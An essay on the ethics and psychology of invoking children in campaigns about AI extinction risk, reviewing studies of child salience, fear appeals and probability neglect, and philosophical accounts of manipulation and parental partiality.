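Thoughts of children might also make adults kinder. *The Salience of Children Increases Adult Prosocial Values* (Wolf, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) combined eight experiments with 2,054 people. Some participants wrote about a typical primary-school child. Others wrote about an adult or a visit to a restaurant, or had no writing task. Participants then rated how hard they would try to live by values such as helpfulness and equality, and by self-interested values such as wealth and power.

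People who had described a child leaned slightly more towards the helpful values, by 0.12 of a standard deviation compared with people who had described something else and 0.15 compared with people who had written nothing. A difference of 0.12 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had described a child would have the more helpful values about 53% of the time, against 50% with no effect. Without the restaurant experiment, the 0.12 difference shrank to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Parents and non-parents responded alike. Intentions to help did not change consistently in the experiments that measured them, though people reported more sympathy for others' misfortunes.

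The same researchers also collected money for a bone marrow charity on a British shopping street. More people gave when children made up a larger share of those around. The correlation was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in donations between ten-minute periods. The researchers did not randomly vary the share of children, so something else about those periods may have affected donations.

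A direct test of a campaign was less encouraging. In four experiments with 2,200 British adults, Wolf, Iosifyan and colleagues (2023), in *What about the children?*, used an appeal by Friends of the Earth to double the country's tree cover. Some participants saw the original pictures of nature and others saw pictures of children in nature. In two of the experiments, another group also read that more trees would protect "our children and future generations from harm". All participants could give away part of a real bonus of 50p or £1.

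Pictures of children didn't noticeably increase donations, in samples large enough to detect a fairly small effect. The researchers had tentatively expected the pictures to raise more money. Instead they found fewer medium-sized gifts relative to small ones, and they concluded that including children can backfire. That conclusion is too strong, because only one of their six comparisons between the two versions with children and the original was significant. Even if children made no difference, six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. When the researchers analysed the exact sums instead of sorting them into three groups, they found no effect.

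People who saw children tended to find the arguments for planting trees less convincing, although the arguments were identical. Wolf and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the children irrelevant and distracting. Some listeners may likewise trust a forecast about AI less when a speaker brings children into it, as the marcher in London seemed to do. The researchers also mention a 2009 British government advertisement that caused public outrage by using a bedtime story to warn about climate change.

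It may matter whose children a message mentions. According to Wolf and colleagues, Palomo-Vélez and others found that people expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment after thinking about the consequences for their own children than after thinking about the consequences for the planet. Similarly, telling a woman that her son will die may affect her more than a poster about "children alive today" would. But intentions are easy to state, and people often don't carry them out.

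Messages about the future can work without mentioning children. In a randomized experiment on climate donations, people became more willing to give after writing either a letter to the future or an essay about climate change. Spending time thinking about future harm may have been enough to have this effect. But in two experiments in Spain, Estruch-Garcia (2026) found that information about future climate scenarios did not significantly change people's support for public spending on climate measures or their willingness to pay. Similarly, viewers of *The Day After* thought more about nuclear war, but their views on weapons policy hardly changed.

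### A child with a name

Nina and the daughter in the photograph are particular children, and charities have long believed that people give more to help one named child than to help thousands of unnamed ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested this in 2007 by letting people who had just earned five dollars for answering a survey give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average donation to $1.43.

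Maier and colleagues repeated two of these studies in 2023 with about 1,000 participants, a much larger sample than the originals, and found essentially no advantage for a named child. The repetition wasn't exact, because they asked about hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money. They also reanalysed earlier research on named victims and found signs that journals had mostly published studies that found an effect. This evidence gives campaigners little reason to assume that naming a child will greatly increase support, or critics to assume that it overwhelms an audience.

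Even if the original result holds, it concerns how much people help, not what they believe. Rokia was already hungry, and readers could send money. Nina was a healthy child with a loose tooth, and readers had to decide whether she was in danger. Reading about her might make someone care more about AI without making them think extinction is more likely.

### Fear and something to do

Research on fear appeals has found more positive results than research on named children. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, messages meant to frighten people moved their attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, compared with less frightening messages or no message. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

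The effect was about twice as large when the message told people what they could do about the danger. It was also larger for one-time actions, such as going for a medical test, than for repeated ones. Fear helped a little even without advice, so these results are more favourable to campaigners than the older theory that fear leads to avoidance when people have no way to act on it. But many of the studies were about health, where people can often reduce their own risk, as the smoker can.

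People may believe they can carry out an action but doubt that it will do any good. Wolf and colleagues point out that their participants surely knew how to donate a few pence but may have doubted that it would restore a forest. Similarly, a mother can easily telephone her senator but may doubt that this will stop a company from training its next model. A campaigner who ends a speech with "Call your senator" should therefore explain what a call can realistically achieve. Asking a mother to support a specific bill with a named sponsor gives her a clearer reason to call than demanding that she save her child.

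Researchers who study fear appeals mostly measure whether people do what the message recommends, not whether the danger justifies doing it. A campaign against an imaginary danger could therefore count as a success.

### One per cent and ninety-nine per cent

Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. In a well-known 2001 study, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, which is close to the expected loss. Other students, asked about a short, painful but harmless electric shock, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

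Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that the shock produced a stronger feeling than the loss of money, and that people responded to the feeling. But the students may simply have found it harder to calculate 1% of the value of avoiding a shock, which has no known price, than 1% of $20. Either explanation would matter for the childhood claim, since a child's death is more frightening than a shock and impossible to price.

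Probability neglect can cause too little alarm as well as too much. The students seemed to overreact to an unlikely shock, but they offered surprisingly little to avoid one that was almost certain. A speaker who agrees with MIRI that extinction is more than 90% likely should therefore want listeners to notice the probability, because if they react to "your children could die" the same way at 1% and at 90%, they will underestimate the risk she is describing.

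Moral disapproval can also distort estimates of danger. In work described in UC Irvine's *Moral judgments distort perceptions of risk to a child* (2016), the social scientists Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka gave people stories about a parent who left a child alone, varying only the parent's reason. People thought the child was in more danger when they disapproved of the reason.

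This is a reason for caution about the argument of the father who said that nobody had asked his daughter. His complaint about consent may be fair, but it gives listeners a reason to be angry with the companies, and angry listeners may raise their estimate of the risk without noticing. Someone who admires the companies could mistakenly lower their estimate.

### When more caution is a mistake

None of this makes greater caution a failure of judgment in itself. Suppose a mother thinks that AI will kill everyone with probability *p* unless the companies stop, and that stopping them would remove the danger. Let *L* be how bad she thinks extinction would be, and *C* how bad she thinks the costs of a halt would be. On a simple calculation, she should support a halt if

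*p* × *L* > *C*

If she thinks extinction would be fifty times as bad as a halt, she should support a halt when *p* is above 2%. Suppose somebody then reminds her of her four-year-old son, and after thinking about everything he would lose, she decides that extinction would be a hundred times as bad. She now supports a halt at any risk above 1%. If she put the risk at 1.5% all along, she has changed her mind about the policy without changing her forecast. She has become more cautious, and her judgment may have improved if she hadn't been considering her son's future before.

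If a halt would delay a medicine that her son may need, thinking about him ought to raise *C*, the cost of a halt, as well as *L*. A speaker who mentions him only as a possible victim of AI encourages her to raise only *L*.

Her judgment would be worse, however, if the reminder made her raise *p* from 1.5% to 20%, because her love for her son is not new evidence about AI. It would also be worse if she now supported the same sacrifice whether the risk was 50% or one in a million, or if she stopped caring whether a forecast had any evidence behind it. The higher risk that parents perceived in Eibach and Mock's research could be a mistake of this kind, while the cautious choices could be entirely sensible.

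### A test of the childhood claim

The existing tests of AI messages don't show whether a message about children makes people less sensitive to probability. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages people found compelling, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act after reading about various harms. A poll comparing parents with non-parents wouldn't show this effect either, because the two groups also differ in age, income and much else.

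Researchers could test whether mentioning children changes adults' judgment by giving all participants the same forecast but mentioning children to only half of them. One half would read, "Suppose forecasters say there is a chance that AI will kill everyone by 2039." The other half would read the same sentence followed by "Today's five-year-olds would never grow up." The second sentence adds no information about the danger, since "everyone" already includes today's five-year-olds.

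Within each half, the researchers would randomly tell each person that the chance was 0.5%, 5% or 50%. They would also tell some people that the forecasters' earlier predictions about technology had mostly come true, and others that those predictions had mostly failed. Everyone would then state the highest yearly tax they would accept to fund a programme that removed the danger, and estimate the risk themselves.

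Asking how much tax people would pay for a halt is better than asking whether they support one. A mother who cares enormously about extinction might sensibly support a halt at all three probabilities, which would look like probability neglect even though it wasn't. But by the calculation above, the most she should pay is about *p* × *L*. If thinking about children doubles *L*, it should roughly double that amount at every probability. The figures below are invented to show how the results could differ.

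| Stated chance | No mention of children | Children: more caution | Children: probability neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10 | $20 | $150 |
| 5% | $50 | $100 | $170 |
| 50% | $250 | $500 | $200 |

In the second column, people already respond less to probability than they should under the formula, as people often do. The experiment tests whether mentioning children weakens that response further. In the third column it doesn't, because everyone is willing to pay twice as much but the amounts still rise fivefold with each step. In the last column it does, because people pay a great deal to avoid a small risk, yet at 50% they pay less than those who read nothing about children. Researchers would have to allow for household budgets, since the figures would flatten at the top for anyone who had no more money to offer.

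The other answers would test for the remaining mistakes. People who read about five-year-olds should, on average, give the same estimate of the risk as people who didn't. They should also favor forecasters with good records over those with bad ones as much as everyone else does. If mentioning children narrows this gap in trust, it has made people less responsive to evidence.

The experiment would need about 1,700 people, or about 280 for each combination of message and probability, to have an 80% chance of detecting a flattening of a third of a standard deviation between the lowest and highest probabilities. Separate results for parents and non-parents would require about 3,400. Researchers should also question people again two weeks later, because an effect that disappears in an hour matters much less for a vote than for an immediate online donation.

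In a second version, researchers could ask parents their child's age and put it in the sentence. This would be closer to what the father did when he turned to the woman in the front row, and more likely to upset people. Researchers should say beforehand that the scenario is hypothetical and that real forecasts vary widely, and they should let anyone stop.

If mentioning children made parents more cautious but they still paid attention to the odds and the evidence, campaigners could fairly say it had helped parents see what was at stake. If parents stopped distinguishing between a 0.5% risk and a 50% risk, campaigners who knew this and kept using the sentence would be exploiting a mistake. They could try stating the probability alongside the mention of children and run the experiment again.

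## Does the appeal give a reason, and can one disagree with it?

An experiment could show whether mentioning children makes adults worse at weighing odds and evidence, but not whether children belong in the argument, which depends on what reasons parents have. A parent may also have a good reason that a campaigner uses unfairly.

### What "extinction" leaves out

Humanity could go extinct without anyone dying young, if people had too few babies for long enough. But people who warn about AI mean a catastrophe that would kill everybody, perhaps within a decade or two. "Children alive today may never grow up" makes this clear, while "human extinction" doesn't, so mentioning children can correct a misunderstanding as well as frighten people.

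The word also describes a loss so large that people find it hard to feel. One parent who takes the danger seriously wrote on an online forum that they considered the possible loss of trillions of years of valuable future the worst part, but that their feelings were very often about their son. The parent had recently learned that a friend's spouse had an illness with a 1% chance of killing them, and the news hit the parent hard. Yet the parent wasn't confident that humanity was even 99% likely to survive very advanced AI. This comparison doesn't exaggerate the danger, and it can help someone who already believes there is a 1% risk of extinction take it as seriously as a 1% risk of dying from an illness.

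Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about responsibility for technology, thought people ought to make this kind of effort. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* interprets him as asking people to reflect with emotion and imagination, in a way that might change how they feel about future people. It draws on Aristotle's view that fear alters perception and judgment. This gives a parent a reason to imagine what a daughter would lose, but not a reason to conclude that she is more likely to die.

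### A parent's special reasons

Philosophers use the word "partiality" for the extra weight people give to those close to them. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that if the man has to work out that morality permits him to choose her, he has had "one thought too many". Most people would say the same about a father saving his daughter.

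Philosophers disagree about where the extra weight comes from. Many think it comes from the relationship, which gives a father a reason to protect his daughter that strangers lack. Simon Keller argues that it comes from the daughter herself, whose value makes particular demands on the people close to her. On either view, the woman in the front row doesn't have quite the same reason to protect the daughter as the father does. Her matching reason is to protect her own son. This partly defends the father when he turns to her and says "your son", since he can't tell her about her strongest reason without mentioning the boy.

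Partiality toward one's own children has limits. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that parents may read bedtime stories to their children, even though this gives those children an advantage, because such activities are part of a loving family life. They don't think the same reasoning justifies buying a child a place at an elite school. Derek Parfit pointed out that if all parents put their own children first, all the children can end up worse off.

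Preventing extinction would protect the father's daughter and the woman's son alike, so neither parent would be saving one child at the expense of another. The father's partiality is therefore easier to defend here than in a competition for school places, though it may become harder to defend once we consider who would be made worse off by a halt to AI development.

### What love can't settle

Some parents refuse a measles vaccine for their children and others insist on it, and both usually act out of love. Unvaccinated children are more likely to catch measles, but comparing how much the parents love their children would not show this. A parent who makes the wrong choice can harm the child he is trying to protect.

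Two parents who love their daughter and agree about the danger from AI can still disagree about whether to pause its development. Suppose both put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%. The mother thinks a pause would cut the chance to 5%, because researchers would have time to make the systems safe. The father thinks a pause would raise it to 12%, because less careful developers would take the lead. Given these beliefs, she should support the pause and he should oppose it.

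Parents' love for their children affects how much they should be willing to give up for a given reduction in risk. It also gives parents who disagree about the risk a strong reason to find out who is right. A speaker who treats love as the answer to that question discourages parents from investigating it, even though loving their children requires them to.

### Two ways to define manipulation

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but they differ in how much they cover. Taken literally, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but hardly any political speech. A more useful version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats only hidden influence as manipulation, meaning influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. A broader version includes every non-rational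 influence, with the awkward result that a man manipulates an employer by wearing a good suit to an interview.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle defines manipulating someone as trying to move one of her "psychological levers" away from its ideal setting. The levers are belief, desire and emotion. In his view, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

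For Noggle, the ideal that counts is the one the influencer accepts. He compares this to lying, since someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. He also thinks a rule against manipulation would be pointless if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it.

An appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering the importance the speaker thinks it deserves. He calls this non-rational persuasion but not manipulation. The childhood claim is similar, except that nobody disputed that the children in Rwanda were starving.

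### "My daughter may not grow up"

On the hidden-influence account, a father who says this isn't manipulating anyone, as long as he is openly trying to make people worry. If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, he probably is, because the thought of the girl affects listeners in ways that the odds alone wouldn't. But then asking people to imagine being in another person's place would also be manipulation.

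On Noggle's account, the same words can be manipulative or not, depending on what the speaker believes and intends. If the father puts the risk at 10% and wants his neighbours to feel as worried as he thinks a 10% risk deserves, he is like the speaker who describes the starving children. But if he puts it at one in 10,000 and says "may" because he expects people to hear "probably", he is manipulating them. His sentence is still true, but he wants them to believe something he thinks is false.

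Leaving things out can also be manipulative. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning that most of it goes to salaries and other overheads. A father who withholds his estimate of the risk because it would calm people down is doing something similar.

A harder case is a father who sincerely expects extinction and doesn't mention that the typical surveyed researcher puts the risk far lower, because he fears it would mislead his neighbours. He is offering real reasons for a conclusion he believes. On Noggle's account, he isn't manipulating them if he considers the surveys worthless. But there is a good case for calling this manipulation anyway, since he has decided which evidence his neighbours may weigh, and they might have trusted the surveys more than him.

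### "Your children will die"

Suppose a campaigner who puts the risk at 5% says this to a room of parents. She is lying about how confident she is, so on Noggle's account she is manipulating them. If manipulation had to literally bypass reason, this case would not count, because the parents reason normally from a false premise. The hidden-influence account handles the case better, since the parents don't know that she is misleading them.

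The accounts differ more over a sincere speaker. Yudkowsky believes that everyone will die if companies continue, so on Noggle's account he could say the sentence without manipulating anybody, even if he was wrong. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anybody either. He doesn't excuse the racist, whose behaviour may be worse than manipulation, but he thinks people should criticize it on other grounds. A person who sincerely repeats a bad forecast may likewise deserve blame for not checking it.

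Critics find this too generous. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats Noggle's account as the most significant of its kind. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the view that manipulation is trickery the most influential, but argues that it "fails where it matters most". Jason Hanna defends an alternative, which is to judge influence by whether it really leads people into error, whatever the speaker thinks. Yudkowsky's critics would then have to refute his forecast before they could call him a manipulator, and by that point the accusation would add little to the refutation.

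The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Klenk's proposal that manipulation is a kind of negligence. The manipulator picks a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reason to do what she wants. This fits some campaigning better than Noggle's account does. A campaigner may believe the forecast, learn from a test that "your children" works better than "everyone", and switch to it without asking why it works. She hasn't lied or tried to mislead anyone. But if the phrase works because parents stop thinking about the odds, she was negligent not to check.

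Audiences can't easily apply Noggle's test, as he admits, because they would need to know what a stranger believes and intends. He recommends that people examine their own intentions instead of hurrying to blame others. This advice is more useful to a campaigner drafting a speech than to the parents who will hear it, though parents can at least ask the campaigner what probability of extinction she has in mind.

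### "If you loved your children, you would support a pause"

Nothing about this sentence is hidden. The listener knows exactly what the speaker wants, and probably notices the attempt to make her feel guilty. The hidden-influence account therefore doesn't count the sentence as manipulative, even though it looks like the most manipulative of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to the account, noting that guilt trips and nagging are seldom secret.

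By Noggle's account, the speaker is wrong to use the sentence if he knows that loving parents can oppose a pause, because he is then trying to cause guilt that he thinks is undeserved. He may also be wrong to use it because it directs attention to the wrong thing. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill of her fear of losing her job so that her anxiety will make her give in. The fear of being a bad mother is about as relevant to whether an AI treaty would work as Jill's fear is to the holiday plans.

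On this account, a speaker who sincerely thinks that opponents of a pause don't love their children is wrong and insulting, but he isn't manipulating them. That is hard to accept, because what he says puts the same pressure on the listener whether or not he believes it. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure handle this case better, as they did the case of the doctor who told a smoker that a loving father would have quit.

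Noggle has since tried to include pressure in his theory. In his 2025 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, manipulation works by causing a mistake, and giving in against one's better judgment is one kind. This covers a mother who thinks a pause would be disastrous but signs a petition for one because she can't bear her neighbours' stares. It fits less well with a mother who calmly decides to sign because she thinks her signature won't matter and she wants peace with the neighbours. She may have chosen sensibly, but the speaker still got her signature without giving her any reason to think a pause was a good idea.

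Taken as a claim, the sentence means that every parent who loves their children supports a pause, so a single loving parent who opposes one would prove it false. "My daughter may not grow up" is harder to refute. The comparison suggests that campaigners should make claims about the danger to children rather than about whether parents love them, because parents can assess the danger without having to defend their own character.

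### The Child in politics

Some critics object to any politics done on behalf of children. In *No Future*, the queer theorist Lee Edelman (2004) argued that nearly all politics rests on what he called reproductive futurism, the assumption that people must act for the sake of a future represented by the Child. He capitalized the word because he meant an image of innocence in need of protection, not any living child. The New Inquiry's *Against a Dream Deferred* quotes his claim that this image serves "to prescribe what will count as political discourse".

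Edelman's argument is roughly that every political side claims to be building a better future, and the Child is the emblem of that future. Anyone who opposes the Child therefore seems to oppose society itself and can't count as a reasonable participant. Edelman thought this burden fell particularly on queer people, whom conservatives accused of threatening the family and its future. He urged queer people to accept the role instead of protesting that they wanted families too.

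In The New Inquiry's example, opponents of abortion speak for the child, while its defenders appeal to choice and don't dare question the value of a future life. Environmentalists and the Occupy protesters also campaigned for children's future. The writer, who sides with Edelman against "fighting for the children", begins by assuring readers that she or he likes holding strangers' babies, which is itself some evidence for Edelman's point.

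Warnings of extinction from AI seem to fit his theory very well. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Make This a Different Future* discusses a later book in this tradition, Rebekah Sheldon's *The Child to Come*, in which the child is both the promise of the future and the focus of anxiety about it. The father with the four-year-old relies on that anxiety, while the optimists in *The AI Doc* relied on the promise when they said there had never been a better time to be born.

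But if both sides can speak for the Child, mentioning the Child can't rule out either side. Edelman's theory implies that people will struggle to say that children's future doesn't matter. Most opponents of a pause want to say instead that it would fail, and the theory doesn't imply that they will struggle to say that. So even if Edelman is right about politics in general, the appeal leaves room for the disagreement that parents and lawmakers actually have.

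There are also reasons to doubt that Edelman is right about politics in general. John Brenkman's *Queer Post-Politics* (2002), a reply to an early version of the argument, questioned whether psychoanalytic ideas could support a theory of politics at all. The philosopher Nina Power objected in *Non-Reproductive Futurism* (2009) that Edelman took too many of his examples from the American Christian right. Governments that praise the family also cut nursery budgets and offer fathers very little leave, so the image of the child evidently doesn't dictate what they do.

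Power prefers Jacques Rancière's view that disagreement makes politics rational. Rancière was especially interested in people nobody hears. The children in these appeals often belong to that group, because parents and campaigners speak about them but seldom ask what they think.

### "Think of the children"

Many people know the use of children to silence disagreement as a joke. In a 1996 episode of *The Simpsons*, Helen Lovejoy, the minister's wife, begs the town to think of the children during an argument about bears, and she repeats the plea in other episodes whenever logic fails. Critics have made the same point seriously. The ethicist Jack Marshall wrote in 2005 that "think of the children" ends discussion with an argument nobody can answer. Andrew Scahill argued in 2011 that a speaker who is "for the children" leaves opponents in the impossible position of being against them.

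Both writers are interpreting how the phrase works, and neither measured how often it keeps people quiet. The phrase also has a respectable history. American campaigners used it in 1914 against child labour, when the issue was entirely about working children and employers were avoiding thinking about them.

A 2002 debating textbook, *Art, Argument, and Advocacy*, illustrates the bad use of this appeal with a speaker who admits that a missile defence plan has detractors, then asks whether someone won't please think of the children. Children are relevant to missile defence, since a missile would kill them along with everybody else, but the speaker wrongly uses them to answer the detractors. If a detractor objects that the system would miss most of the missiles, the children's deaths are a reason to want a system that works, and the speaker still hasn't shown that this one does.

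The same test applies to AI. If the father opens by saying that his daughter may not grow up, he is telling people what he thinks is at stake. But suppose a neighbour objects that other countries would ignore a treaty, and the father replies, "Tell that to my daughter." He is now using her to avoid the objection, which leaves the neighbour no room to disagree, even though the girl and the forecast are the same as before.

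Opponents can dispute a remedy even when nearly everyone supports the cause. Time's *The Children's Crusade*, a profile of Marian Wright Edelman, who founded the Children's Defense Fund in 1973, asks who would ever stand against children. It reports a poll in which 73% of people wanted more of their taxes to go to programmes for the young. It also quotes a critic who said there was no evidence that thirty years of one kind of effort had helped children, except in cases of severe malnutrition. The critic may have been wrong, but he was arguing about what works rather than whether children matter.

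Disagreeing is harder in person, especially with a parent in tears. Speakers can make it easier by saying what would change their minds, or by asking a listener which part of the argument she doubts. A mother who asks, "Do you doubt the danger or the treaty?" makes clear that either answer is acceptable.

### Sick children and their cures

Opponents of a pause make a moral accusation too. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that a death was "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but people had stopped that AI from existing. He wasn't writing about children in particular, but his argument easily extends to them. The parent who wrote about the 1% illness noted that, for someone whose child has cancer, the hope of rapid medical breakthroughs could easily outweigh other feelings about AI.

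A mother might stand up after the father and say, "My daughter has leukaemia. If you pause AI, you will kill her." He might want to reply that he is very sorry, but that a pause wouldn't stop all medical research and nobody knows whether AI would find a cure in time. If he is entitled to dispute her forecast and her account of the remedy, his listeners were entitled to dispute his.

They are also fairly good objections. A new drug usually needs years of trials after its discovery, so a pause that began tomorrow might make little difference to a girl who is already very ill. A halt to the largest training runs could exempt specialized medical software. And many children with cancer die because they don't get treatments that already exist. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 80% of children with cancer survive in rich countries, but fewer than 30% do in many poorer ones.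 Better hospitals would save many of the children who now die, without any advance in AI.

Still, a long halt would probably lead to some children's deaths, and campaigners for one should say so. Suppose it led to 100,000 children's deaths a year for ten years, or a million in total. That figure is invented and may well be too high. The world has about 2.4 billion people under eighteen, so counting only children's lives, the halt would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 2,400. Someone who accepts even a small fraction of Hubinger's estimate should find a reduction of that size easy to believe, if the halt would work. Andreessen would reject the estimate. He has called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, so his charge of murder depends on a forecast just as much as Yudkowsky's warning does.

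The sick girl's case also shows a limit of appealing to a parent's partiality. Suppose she will die within two years unless somebody finds a new treatment. If we use Hubinger's figure and assume a constant yearly risk, the chance that AI kills everyone in that time is about 2%. She would lose at most two years of life if that happened, whereas a cure could give her seventy, so even a 1% chance of a cure would outweigh the risk. If her mother considers only her daughter's interests, she should want AI to go faster, while the father with the healthy four-year-old should want it to slow down.

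The two parents can accept the same facts and still disagree, because each loves a different child. Each may speak for their own daughter, but a legislator has to weigh both girls equally, along with children whose parents didn't come to the meeting. The New Inquiry complains that people let actual children suffer for the sake of the imagined Child. That would be a fair criticism of a campaigner who never mentioned the sick girl, but a government could give her interests full weight and still choose a halt.

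### Parents who know the arguments

Parents who understand the argument that AI could cause human extinction don't all reach the same conclusion about what to do. Elon Musk, who has more than ten children, signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction the same year and kept running OpenAI after his first child was born in 2025. Both men have a great deal of money and power at stake, which may have affected their judgment, so they are poor guides to whether the risk is worth taking. But a change in how much Musk loved his children is an unlikely explanation for his two decisions.

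People with less to gain also disagree. One parent, who lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son, replied to the forum post about the 1% illness. The boy spent his first days in intensive care, with worse odds of survival than the parent thinks he has now. The parent considers the danger from global catastrophes unacceptably high but believes the boy is more likely than not to reach old age, and has decided that worrying does no good.

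The parent who wrote the post took comfort from a friend's remark that AI would, on average, lengthen their son's life. This can be true even if there is a substantial chance that AI will kill him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI shortens his life by seventy years and a 20% chance that it lengthens it by fifty. The expected loss is seven years and the expected gain is ten, so on average he gains three years. But a parent may reasonably refuse to let the chance of a very long life offset the chance of an early death, and a safer AI that arrived ten years later might offer most of the gain at less risk. The remark is therefore a better reason not to despair than a reason to oppose a pause.

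The economist Robin Hanson, a father of two, debated the danger with Yudkowsky at length in 2008. He thinks it unlikely that one AI will suddenly outgrow everyone's control, and he argued in the magazine *Quillette* in 2023 that a moratorium would be misguided. They disagree partly about forecasts, but Hanson also sees future AIs as a kind of descendant, whose success people might welcome as they welcome their children's. The father with the four-year-old could find that idea appalling, because no machine's success would make up for losing her. He could object to what Hanson values in the long run without doubting that Hanson loves his children.
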